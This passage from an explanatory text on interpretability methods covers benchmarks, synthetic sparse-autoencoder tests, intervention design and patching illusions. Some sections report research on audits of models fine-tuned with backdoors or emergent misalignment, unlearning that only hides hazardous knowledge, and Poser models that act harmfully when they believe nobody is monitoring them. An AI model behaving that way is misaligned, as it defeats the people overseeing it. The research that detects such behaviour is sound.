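A second part of MIB tests methods for locating a variable inside an activation, using only ordinary models. Mueller and colleagues proposed an algorithm the model might follow, then checked whether patching the proposed location changed the output as the algorithm predicted. The best method was distributed alignment search, which is trained on the algorithm's predictions to find a subspace. For the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions, it matched the predictions 77 per cent of the time in Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers, compared with 63 per cent for selected neurons and 51 per cent for selected SAE features. Over the whole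 benchmark, SAE features were no better than neurons.

Every method did badly at locating the carried 1 in two-digit addition, and the results in Gemma-2 were at chance. Mueller and colleagues could not tell whether the methods had missed the variable or the model had no such variable. Testing on a network with a planted carry would have avoided this ambiguity. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), on a later competition that used MIB, reports gains from combining several circuit searches, filtering out components with unstable effects, and using non-linear methods to locate variables.

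### Synthetic activations with known features

Networks with one small algorithm have too few features to test SAEs, whose purpose is to untangle thousands of them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore did without a network and generated the activations themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions of length 1 in a space of 100 dimensions and called these the true features f_i. Each artificial activation was

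x = Σ b_i c_i f_i

where b_i is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and c_i is a random positive strength. In the simpler version every feature was active with probability 0.00625, which makes 20 active features on average. In the more realistic version the probabilities varied widely, from about 1 in 16 for the most frequent features to about 1 in 316,000 for the rarest, still with about 20 active at once.

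They trained SAEs of four current designs on this data, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active, so that both settings matched the truth. Researchers using real activations can check only how well an SAE's reconstruction x̂ matches x, commonly by its explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

With synthetic data they can also check the features. Korznikov and colleagues took each true feature's cosine similarity to the nearest direction d_j that the SAE had learned:

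recovery(f_i) = max over j of cos(f_i, d_j)

They counted a feature as recovered if this cosine similarity exceeded 0.8. Random directions would fall well short of that threshold. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude, and the best of 3,200 random candidates would reach roughly 0.35.

With equal frequencies, three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) had an explained variance of about 0.67, which researchers would normally consider reasonably good. But BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, and the other two recovered almost none. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. This shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so a lack of information does not explain the other designs' failures.

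An SAE can reconstruct the data well without recovering the true features because 3,200 directions share a space of only 100 dimensions. Many different sets of 20 directions can come close to the same point, so the SAE can learn a dictionary that has little in common with the true one. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK avoided this problem because it fixes the number of active features for each input. BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch, which allows more alternative solutions.

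With realistic frequencies, explained variance was 0.71 for all four designs. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. No design showed that the rest were recoverable, so these figures may partly reflect how seldom the rare features appeared in the data. They still rule out treating an explained variance of 0.71 as evidence that an SAE has found most of the true features. (The same researchers also compared SAEs trained on real activations with SAEs that had frozen random parts, which is a negative control.)

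### Language models with a planted behaviour

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of examples. Researchers use it to plant a hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. They know the training examples, the intended behaviour and the original weights, but not which components now produce the behaviour, so they cannot score a proposed circuit. Instead, an auditor who has not been told about the behaviour examines the model, and the method passes if it helps the auditor identify what was planted.

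Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used such an audit to test a method that describes activations in words. One copy of a language model turns an activation into text, a second copy turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. As with SAEs, good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents did better with these descriptions than without them, and agents that had them could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

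In November 2026 Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which describes a method for auditing fine-tuned open models by comparing each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning. Some of the models had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad misbehaviour, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had, which suggests that at least some planted behaviours rely on naturally learned mechanisms.

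But fine-tuning may not have its intended effect. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that others had fine-tuned to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the fine-tuning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A researcher who assumed that these models lacked the knowledge would wrongly penalise any interpretability method that found it.

Narrow fine-tuning can also make an audit too easy. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) took the first few tokens of unrelated text and compared models' activations on them before and after fine-tuning. When they steered the models with the difference, the models wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data. An agent with access to this difference identified the subject of the fine-tuning better than agents that could only prompt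 the model. Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace from the activations. A method that passes an audit on a narrowly fine-tuned model may therefore be detecting this trace, and could fail on behaviour that emerged gradually in ordinary training. An audit is a harder test if the model was fine-tuned on mixed data or if the original model is unavailable for comparison.

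### Whether planted mechanisms are too clean

The main objection to all these tests is that planted mechanisms are cleaner than natural ones. Gupta and colleagues concede that their networks are very small and run one algorithm each, whereas a language model does many things at once with the same components. They did find that their networks behave more like ordinarily trained ones than compiled networks do. After they removed the components that ACDC had rejected, the remaining accuracy of their networks correlated more closely with that of the ordinary ones. But those ordinary networks were also small and had learned the same simple tasks. A little evidence comes from a larger model, Llama-3-8B, where Khan and colleagues' best agent correctly explained 8 of 10 components in an addition circuit that other researchers had found.

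Gupta and colleagues reply that a method that fails on their networks will not give faithful results on large language models either. If the planted case is easier, the recovery rate there is an upper limit on the method's sensitivity elsewhere, which restricts what a null result can show. Suppose an SAE trained on a real model has no feature for some concept. By the formula for null results, with a false-alarm rate near zero, this favours "the model has no such feature" by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 0.43) ≈ 1.8 at TopK's recovery rate, and about 1.1 at 8 per cent. The evidence would be stronger for a very common feature, since the SAEs recovered those more often.

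The reply holds only if the planted case is easier in every way that matters to the method. Gupta and colleagues' networks are a counterexample because their gradients are tiny, and exact patching's poor score on MIB's known circuit may be another. A failure is most informative when a different method passes the same test, as TopK did when the frequencies were equal.

The synthetic features may also be harder to recover than real ones. Korznikov and colleagues assume superposition, with 32 features for every dimension and no relation between features that share a direction. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern networks are understandable as they are. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, the low recovery rates come from a problem that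 seldom arises in real networks, but SAEs would also be much less necessary.

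## Choosing an intervention on which rival explanations disagree

A method that recovers planted mechanisms can still give an ambiguous result on an ordinary model, because several explanations may predict the same effect. In the cities example, running the ablation on more prompts would measure the drop in the Rome–Paris gap more precisely but wouldn't show what caused it. The researcher needs a decisive intervention, one for which the rival explanations predict different results.

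### Writing down the predictions

The researcher lists the claim and its rivals, works out what each predicts for several possible edits, and then runs an edit for which the predictions differ. For example, the claim might be that the activation at the landmark's last token represents the city the landmark is in. One rival is that changing this activation only disrupts the model. Another is that the activation doesn't represent cities and only makes one output word, "Rome" or "Paris", more likely.

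| Edit | If the activation carries the city | If the edit only disturbs the model | If the activation only favours a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate v on "The Colosseum is in" | The gap shrinks | The gap shrinks | The gap shrinks |
| Patch in the Trevi Fountain | The gap stays near +4 | The gap shrinks | The gap stays near +4 |
| Patch in the Louvre | "Paris" overtakes "Rome" | The gap shrinks towards zero | "Paris" overtakes "Rome" |
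| Patch the Louvre into "The main language spoken around the Colosseum is" | "French" overtakes "Italian" | "Italian" loses some of its lead | "Paris" becomes likelier, and "Italian" still beats "French" |

The Trevi and Louvre patches can rule out the explanation that patching only disturbs the model, but not the explanation that it promotes a particular word. The language prompt separates all three explanations because the model has to use the patched activation to answer a different question. But if the patch came from "The main language spoken around the Louvre is", the activation might already favour the word "French", and two of the explanations would again predict the same answer.

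The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the probabilities that two explanations gave to the observed result. Suppose the city claim gives a 95 per cent chance that ablation shrinks the gap, and disturbance gives 90 per cent. Seeing the gap shrink then favours the claim by a factor of only 1.06. If the claim gives "French" an 80 per cent chance of winning on the language prompt and the word explanation gives it 5 per cent, a win for "French" favours the claim by a factor of 16. (These probabilities are invented.)

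### Two pathways to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical errors in the field, works through a network small enough to check every prediction by hand. The input X is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X. The output is

Y = A OR B

which is 1 if at least one of the nodes is 1. The network therefore always outputs X, and either node would be enough to produce that output.

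The four candidate circuits contain neither node, A alone, B alone, and both nodes. To test a candidate, the researcher sets every node outside it to 0 and compares the output with that of the full network. With A alone, Y = A OR 0 = X, which is right for every input. The circuits with B alone and with both nodes are also right for every input. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever X is 1, which happens with probability p.

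Three circuits fit perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both nodes together. No amount of further data from the unedited network could separate them. A preference for small circuits would eliminate the one with both nodes, but no rule that treats the two nodes alike could choose between A alone and B alone.

Editing a node can distinguish between the three circuits, because the edit has no effect on a circuit that doesn't include that node. Each cell below gives the output for X = 0, then for X = 1.

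| Edit | Full network | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Set A to 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Setting A to 1 refutes the circuit containing only B, and setting B to 1 refutes the circuit containing only A. This leaves the circuit with both nodes, which we would have rejected if we preferred small circuits. Setting A first to 1 and then to 0 would also leave only this circuit, without intervening on B. The choice of input also matters. If every test input had X = 1, setting A to 1 would leave the output of the network and all three circuits at 1, so it would not eliminate any of the circuits.

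A is 1 on an input with X = 1, so a researcher could also set A to 1 by patching in its value from such an input. Researchers call a patch an interchange intervention when they use it to test a proposed algorithm, as in the second part of the MIB benchmark. They make the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, and the interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree.

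Adding edits to the test can only shrink the set of explanations that fit every result perfectly. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cautions that two incompatible explanations can have equally high interchange-intervention accuracy. If the researcher can choose a very flexible mapping between the algorithm's variables and the activations, the accuracy can be high even when the network does not implement that algorithm. The OR network's two pathways are also easy to see. In a large network, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and finding the edits that separate them is an unsolved problem.

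### Noising and denoising

In language models, researchers usually make such edits with a pair of prompts, a clean one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, and if the behaviour breaks, the clean activation was necessary to maintain it. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and if the behaviour returns, the clean activation was sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

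In the OR network, let X = 1 be the clean input and X = 0 the corrupted one. Noising A sets it to 0 in the clean run, but B is still 1, so the output does not change. Denoising A sets it to 1 in the corrupted run, which restores the output. In a network with Y = A AND B, noising either node changes the output to 0, but denoising only one leaves it at 0 because the other node is still 0.

| What A does | Noising A | Denoising A |
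|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough (OR) | No effect | Restores the behaviour |
| The network needs both A and B (AND) | Breaks the behaviour | No effect |
| A plays no part | No effect | No effect |

With noising alone, a researcher cannot tell an unused component from one that has a substitute, and with denoising alone, they cannot tell it from one that needs a partner. Using both separates the three cases. Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND structures where a later attention head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where parallel heads do the same job, including backup heads. Real components have partial effects, so an experimenter will see larger and smaller changes instead of the clean pattern in the table.

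Whether a structure looks like AND or OR also depends on which prompt counts as clean. If X = 0 were the clean input in the OR network, noising A would set it to 1 and change the output, while denoising A would leave B at 1 and not restore the clean output. This is the pattern for AND. Calling a component "necessary" therefore means little without naming both prompts.

Denoising can also overstate the importance of late components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because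 its clean value already reflects the earlier steps. Denoising the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still corrupted. A researcher who relied on denoising would therefore find only the neuron.

Rival explanations can involve the same components but different connections between them. Suppose patching component A changes the output C, and a later component B also affects C. A may act on C through B, or it may act on C directly while B reads A and amplifies or dampens its effect. Patching whole components gives the same results in both cases. Path patching changes only what one component receives from another, so a researcher can patch A's direct contribution to C and leave B's input alone. This changes C only if A acts on C directly.

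### Many circuits for one behaviour

The OR network had three perfect circuits, and trained networks can have far more. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logic functions and listed every valid explanation of each one. They found several zero-error circuits in one network, several interpretations of one circuit, and several algorithms that matched the network under interventions. The number of explanations grew dramatically with network size. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits remained even after selecting for both accuracy and small size.

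Bayat Makou and colleagues accept that circuits are not unique but argue that two circuits with different edges may still be the same mechanism. They studied five open Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. The input is a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated tokens and then "A B C" again, and the model has to continue with "D". Each sequence used tokens from one of four bands of training-data frequency, or from a mixture of all four. They ran the circuit search ACDC three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

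The circuits at first seemed specialised by frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared on average 38.5 per cent of their combined edges, compared with 36.6 per cent for two circuits from different bands. The difference was similarly small in the other models, but its confidence interval excluded zero in all five models. The model might use different mechanisms for rare and common tokens, or it might use one mechanism with several interchangeable routes, in which case slight differences in the inputs could affect which route the search finds.

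These explanations disagree about what happens when edges from one band's circuit have to process tokens from another band. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that all five conditions shared, added the edges found only in one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the edges' own band

The ratio should be far below 1 if rare and common tokens have separate mechanisms, and close to 1 if the routes are interchangeable. It ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest, so edges supposedly specialised for one type of token helped nearly as much with the other.

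A ratio near 1 would mean little if the procedure always gave that result, so the researchers built a positive control. They trained small transformers on a task in which the opening token tells the model either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations had confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and that answering from the table relied on MLP layers. In those six, the transfer efficiency was −0.06, and circuits for the two rules shared only 21 per cent of their edges, compared with 79 per cent for repeated searches on the same rule. The procedure can evidently detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as different as these.

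Bayat Makou and colleagues also carried out interchange interventions between frequency bands. In the four larger models, swapping in the residual stream from another band's prompt made the model give that prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time, and swaps within a band did no better. This is weaker evidence than the transfer test because the figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was in the last quarter of every model. By then the residual stream may already contain the answer, and either of two different mechanisms could have put it there.

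In the transfer test, edges still helped slightly more on their own band, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced values with zeros, but that edit left the three largest models close to chance, where any advantage would be hard to see. They also treated each edge as one unit across all token positions, so they could have missed specialisation at particular positions. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the ratio was 0.94 to 0.99. Both tasks are simple, and a behaviour that a model can produce in several ways might give a different result.

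Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that pass a given set of tests, while Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits with different edges also function differently. Both results are reasons not to present the output of one search as the only circuit for a task. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges that ACDC found for a band appeared in all three runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that recur in most runs. In the four larger models, the edges present in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the accuracy gap between the fully shared edges and the complete circuits.

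### Editing a state that the model has to update

Even if we know that a component matters, its activations may hold a value that later layers use in a calculation, or they may only push the output in one direction. Shih and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with a task in which the model repeatedly updates a state by a known rule. If an edit changes the stored state, what the model writes next should follow from applying the rule to the new state.

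The model reads a starting state and a list of moves, then writes the state after each move. Each of the eight states combines one of four regions with one of two phases. The region depends only on which moves have occurred, whereas the phase also depends on their order. One version of the task follows the multiplication of the quaternions ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, in which i·j = k but j·i = −k. The letter can be thought of as the region and the sign as the phase, so reversing the order of two moves can change the phase but not the region. The other version uses the symmetries of a square. For each version, Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model, on 11,346 examples that included every intermediate state.

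At test time they supplied the correct states up to a certain point and then edited the residual stream at layer 12, at the token for the current phase. Let z be the activation there, s the current state, and s̃ the state with the same region and the opposite phase. With μ(s) as the average activation in state s, the edited activation is

z̃ = z + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

where Π keeps only the part of the difference inside a 16-dimensional subspace. The researchers had fitted this subspace on separate examples to capture the difference between the two phases. The edit did not change the visible text, which still showed the old phase.

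Suppose the current state is k and the next move multiplies it by i. The correct next state is i·k = −j. If the edit changes k to −k, the next state should be i·(−k) = j, with the opposite sign. The model wrote the phase that follows from the edited state on 80 per cent of the quaternion items and 91 per cent of the square-symmetry items. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or in directions perpendicular to the fitted subspace, produced that phase on about 2 per cent.

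These random edits have the same rank as the real one but may differ in size. Projecting a vector onto 16 random dimensions out of 3,584 preserves only about 7 per cent of its length, so a comparison without rescaling would favour the real edit. Two tests that do not depend on random edits provide stronger evidence.

In the move-swap test, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and varied the next move, using pairs of moves that should lead to opposite phases. If the edit forced a certain answer, the model would write the same phase after either move, and so would match the phase required by the actual move no more often than the opposite phase. The model wrote the required phase more often than the opposite one, by 57 percentage points for the quaternions and 68 for the square.

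The conflicting-continuation test addresses the possibility that an activation from another run changes the answer by carrying over that run's next phase. The prompt lists all the moves in advance, so the model may already have worked out the next phase when it writes the current one. Shih and colleagues therefore injected the state from a single real run whose own next phase conflicted with the one that the current move required. The model followed the current move on 80 per cent of the quaternion items and 90 per cent of the square items, and followed the injected run's continuation on the rest.

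| Rival explanation | Test | What the rival predicts | Result (quaternions, square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any edit of this rank redirects the model | Edits in random or perpendicular directions | About the same agreement as for the real edit | 2% against 80% and 91% |
| The phase is readable at this token, but the model does not calculate with it | The real edit | The model keeps to the original next phase | 80% and 91% follow the edited state |
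| The edit forces a fixed answer | Move swap | A difference of 0 between the two moves | +57 and +68 points |
| The injected activation carries its own next answer | Conflicting continuation | The model follows the injected run | 80% and 90% follow the current move |

These tests do not rule out one rather contrived explanation, that the edit somehow reverses whichever phase the model was about to write. Such an edit would give the same results because, in both versions of the task, flipping the current phase always flips the next one, whatever the move. This explanation seems unlikely, since the edit only shifts the activation from the average for one phase towards the average for the other. A task with three phases could rule it out.

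Shih and colleagues also applied the edit to the original Qwen model and to a copy fine-tuned on the same moves with only the final answers. A probe could read the current phase perfectly in both, because the phase is the token at that position, but after the edit their next phase agreed with the edited state only at chance, around 50 per cent. The edit's effect therefore depended on training on the intermediate states. The main results also held in Mistral-7B, where agreement with the edited state was 93 and 94 per cent.

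The effect was less consistent when the model had to write the earlier states itself. The final answer followed the edited state on 85 per cent of the square items and 72 per cent of the quaternion items. But only 66 per cent of next phases did so on the quaternion items, below the 70 per cent criterion the researchers had set in advance. The final answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because once the model has written one altered phase, it can continue from its own text without any lasting change to its activations.

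The experiment is a good example of how to design an intervention, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary language models store states in this form. Shih and colleagues trained the models to write the state down. They also knew the update rule because they had chosen it, whereas nobody knows the rule for most behaviours of interest.

### Changing the answer labels under a fixed vector

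A researcher who has no update rule to work with can still change how the model has to express its answer. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this for steering vectors built from multiple-choice questions. They used NormBank, a dataset in which the same behaviour may be taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. To build a vector, they took pairs of prompts with different correct judgements and averaged the difference between their activations just before the answer, a method called contrastive activation addition. In all these prompts, A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected.

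Suppose adding such a vector makes the model choose C more often. The vector may promote the judgement "expected", the label C, or whichever option is in the third row. Gao and colleagues kept the vector fixed and reassigned the labels. If A now stands for "expected", B for "taboo" and C for "normal", a vector that promotes the judgement should make the model choose A more often, whereas one that promotes the label should still make it choose C more often.

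They tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how much steering changed the log-likelihood gap between the target answer and its alternative, then subtracted the change from random vectors of the same length. With the original labels, the gap rose by 4.63. Across the five possible reassignments, the gap between the old labels still rose by 3.00 to 4.13. The change in the gap between the intended judgements ranged from −0.97 to +2.18, and in two of the five cases steering moved the model away from the judgement the vector was supposed to promote.

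Gao and colleagues used a larger design to separate the effects of labels and rows. They combined six assignments of judgements to labels, three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six row orders, giving 108 conditions. A vector built to favour C also favoured Z and 3, though less strongly, so the letter C alone did not explain the effect. An option's place in the sequence of labels had more influence than its row in all four models, and more than the judgement in three. In Qwen, the judgement had the larger effect, by 0.65.

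The label effect seems to come from how the vectors were built. When Gao and colleagues built them from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the options, the effect fell by 98 per cent. They also isolated the part of the original vector along the directions to which the label logits were most sensitive. This part had 15 per cent of the vector's squared length but produced 96 per cent of the label effect.

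Other data gave mixed results. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the effect again followed the labels on average, with Qwen again the exception. On Social Chemistry 101, where the options are that an action is bad, ok or good, the intended judgement had the larger effect under all five reassignments. So a researcher cannot assume either outcome for a new vector. (Shih and colleagues reassigned labels in a similar way for another kind of averaged steering vector, and its effect did not follow the new assignment either.)

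Open-ended answers remove the labels. Gao and colleagues tried published vectors for three behaviours on two Llama-2 chat models and had language models score the free text. The hallucination vector increased hallucination in both multiple-choice answers and free text. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but no clear effect on free text. The sycophancy vector increased sycophancy in free text, although the multiple-choice score went down.

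### Adding and subtracting the same vector

A simpler test needs no new prompts or labels. If a direction separates two values of a variable and the model uses it, adding the direction should push the output one way and subtracting it should push the output the other way. General disturbance has no such preference, so it should have a similar effect with either sign. If Δ(+v) and Δ(−v) are the changes in the output measure, the experimenter can split them into two parts:

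reversing part = (Δ(+v) − Δ(−v)) / 2

shared part = (Δ(+v) + Δ(−v)) / 2

If adding v changes the measure by +3 and subtracting v changes it by −1, the part of the effect that reverses with the sign of v is 2, and the part that is the same in both cases is 1. An experimenter who only added v would have attributed all 3 units to the direction.

*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes a vector that failed this test completely. The case comes from Poser, a 2024 collection of models and role-play scenarios by Clymer and colleagues. Some of these models choose a harmful action when the scenario implies that nobody is monitoring them and a harmless one otherwise. Clymer's team looked for a vector that controlled this choice, using only prompts on which the models behaved well. Adding the vector and subtracting it both made the models choose the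 harmful action. If Clymer's team had tried only one sign, they could easily have concluded that they had found a direction for harmful behaviour.

In one of the Poser models, the later experiment did find a vector whose effect reversed when it was subtracted instead of added. The researchers optimised it at layer 10 to change the model's answer on a single prompt. In new scenarios, adding it turned 93.4 per cent of harmless choices into harmful ones, and subtracting it turned 83.4 per cent of harmful choices into harmless ones. Subtracting it changed only 1.1 per cent of harmless choices, but adding it changed 15.9 per cent of harmful ones, so the effect did not depend only on whether the vector was added or subtracted. These figures are for the best of several vectors and probably overstate the effect somewhat.

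Passing the test rules out disturbance that is the same for both signs, but not a direct effect on a word or an answer label, which would also change sign. A vector can also fail the test because of a ceiling effect. If a model already behaves harmlessly in every scenario, subtracting a vector for harmful behaviour cannot make its behaviour any less harmful. That could not have happened with the original Poser vector, because subtracting it made the models choose the harmful action.

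## Interventions that change the output for the wrong reason

An edit can produce the output that a claim predicts, but through a mechanism that the model does not use on ordinary inputs. An ablation can also remove a part that the model does use and hardly change the output.

### Patching along a direction

A component may hold several variables at once, so researchers often patch only the part of its activation that lies along one direction. If h is the activation in the run they are editing and h′ is the saved activation, patching along a direction v of length 1 gives

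patched h = h + (h′·v − h·v)v

Replacing the component of h along v with that of h′ changes the output only if h and h′ differ along v and later layers respond to movement along v. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions.

A hypothetical activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 for landmarks in Rome and −1 for landmarks in Paris, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every landmark, but raising it would make later layers favour "Rome" and lowering it would make them favour "Paris". The Colosseum's activation is then (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (−1, 0). Copying the Louvre's whole activation, or either coordinate alone, into the Colosseum run doesn't change the output, because the second coordinate stays at 0.

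Patching along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, is different. Here h·v = 1/√2 and h′·v = −1/√2, so

patched h = (1, 0) − (2/√2)(1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1)

The second coordinate has moved from 0 to −1, and the model now favours "Paris". In general, if the first coordinate is a in the edited run and b in the saved one, the patch sets the second coordinate to (b − a)/2. A patch from the Trevi Fountain would change nothing, because a and b would be equal. This direction would therefore pass the test with the Louvre and the Trevi Fountain, although the model does not use this activation to tell the cities apart.

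Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant. They found an approximate example in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. To choose "Mary" over the repeated name, "John", the model tracks which name came first. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream, and heads in later layers read it. The layer 8 MLP sits between them, but an earlier analysis had found no significant contribution from it. This MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so its neuron activity can vary in at least 2,304 dimensions without changing the MLP's output.

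Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to train a direction at each of two sites, the neurons of this MLP and the residual stream just after it. They then measured how much of the logit gap between the two names each patch removed. A figure above 100 per cent means that, on average, the model came to prefer the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
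|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, patching one direction had a large effect, while patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when the part that could not influence later layers was removed. In the residual stream, all three patches worked, although the disconnected part there was approximated as whatever the three main heads that read the information ignore. The recommended check is to compare the effect of patching a direction with the effects of the other two patches. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such a direction can exist whatever the layer has learned.

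### The reply and the later evidence

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, and that a genuine representation will usually include some of this variation. If removing that variation weakens the intervention's effect, this does not show that the representation is false.

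Wu and colleagues support this with Makelov and colleagues' own toy network. Its hidden layer for input x is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries the signal, so its direction should pass the check. But when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of that direction, only 20 per cent of the effect remained. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

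That figure depends on scaling. The remaining direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is shorter than 1, but the patching formula assumes a length of exactly 1. With the direction rescaled to length 1, the patch gives a hidden layer of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which is the full effect. The check still can't distinguish the genuine direction from the illusory one, because only one direction in the toy network affects the output. Both reduce to that direction, so both pass.

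Wu and colleagues also dispute the GPT-2 result. The MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They also argue that a patch can remove half of a gap without affecting behaviour, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The average gap in this experiment was much larger, at about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 47 per cent of it lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, a substantial change even though the answer usually stays the same. Wu and colleagues obtained almost the same accuracy in their own experiment and agree that the MLP holds hardly any information about name position, so the two teams disagree mainly about what a partial effect means.

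Their objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had also found directions in GPT2-XL that made the model give a different fact, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower's location. They trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so training may simply have found a direction that produces the other answer.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how readily a search exploits a hidden pathway when one exists. They planted pathways in four open models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an edit could activate them. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see whether a successful patch had depended on them. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", distributed alignment search relied mainly on planted pathways in 81 to 100 per cent of its successes for the three types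 of pathway that push neurons outside their usual range. On subject-verb agreement, the share ranged from 0.2 to 76 per cent.

Liu and Chen then looked for natural hidden pathways in the unmodified models. After each patch, they limited every neuron they examined in later layers to its usual range on prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. With standard patches, at most 0.8 per cent of successes in any model and task depended on activity outside that range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on subject-verb agreement. When they forced the search to avoid the most obvious directions, 49 of 154 successes appeared to depend on such activity. Liu and Chen call these candidates because the true mechanism is unknown.

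In a positive control with planted pathways, the check flagged 80 to 94 per cent of the successes that relied on out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6 per cent when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. It could therefore have missed pathways of the second kind. Liu and Chen also patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely, rather than the neurons inside an MLP. So a trained search can exploit a hidden pathway, but how often this happens inside the MLPs of ordinary models is still unknown.

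### Compensation after an ablation

Later components can respond to an ablation and hide part of its effect, as backup heads do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. It compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit after an ablation, when later layers can respond.

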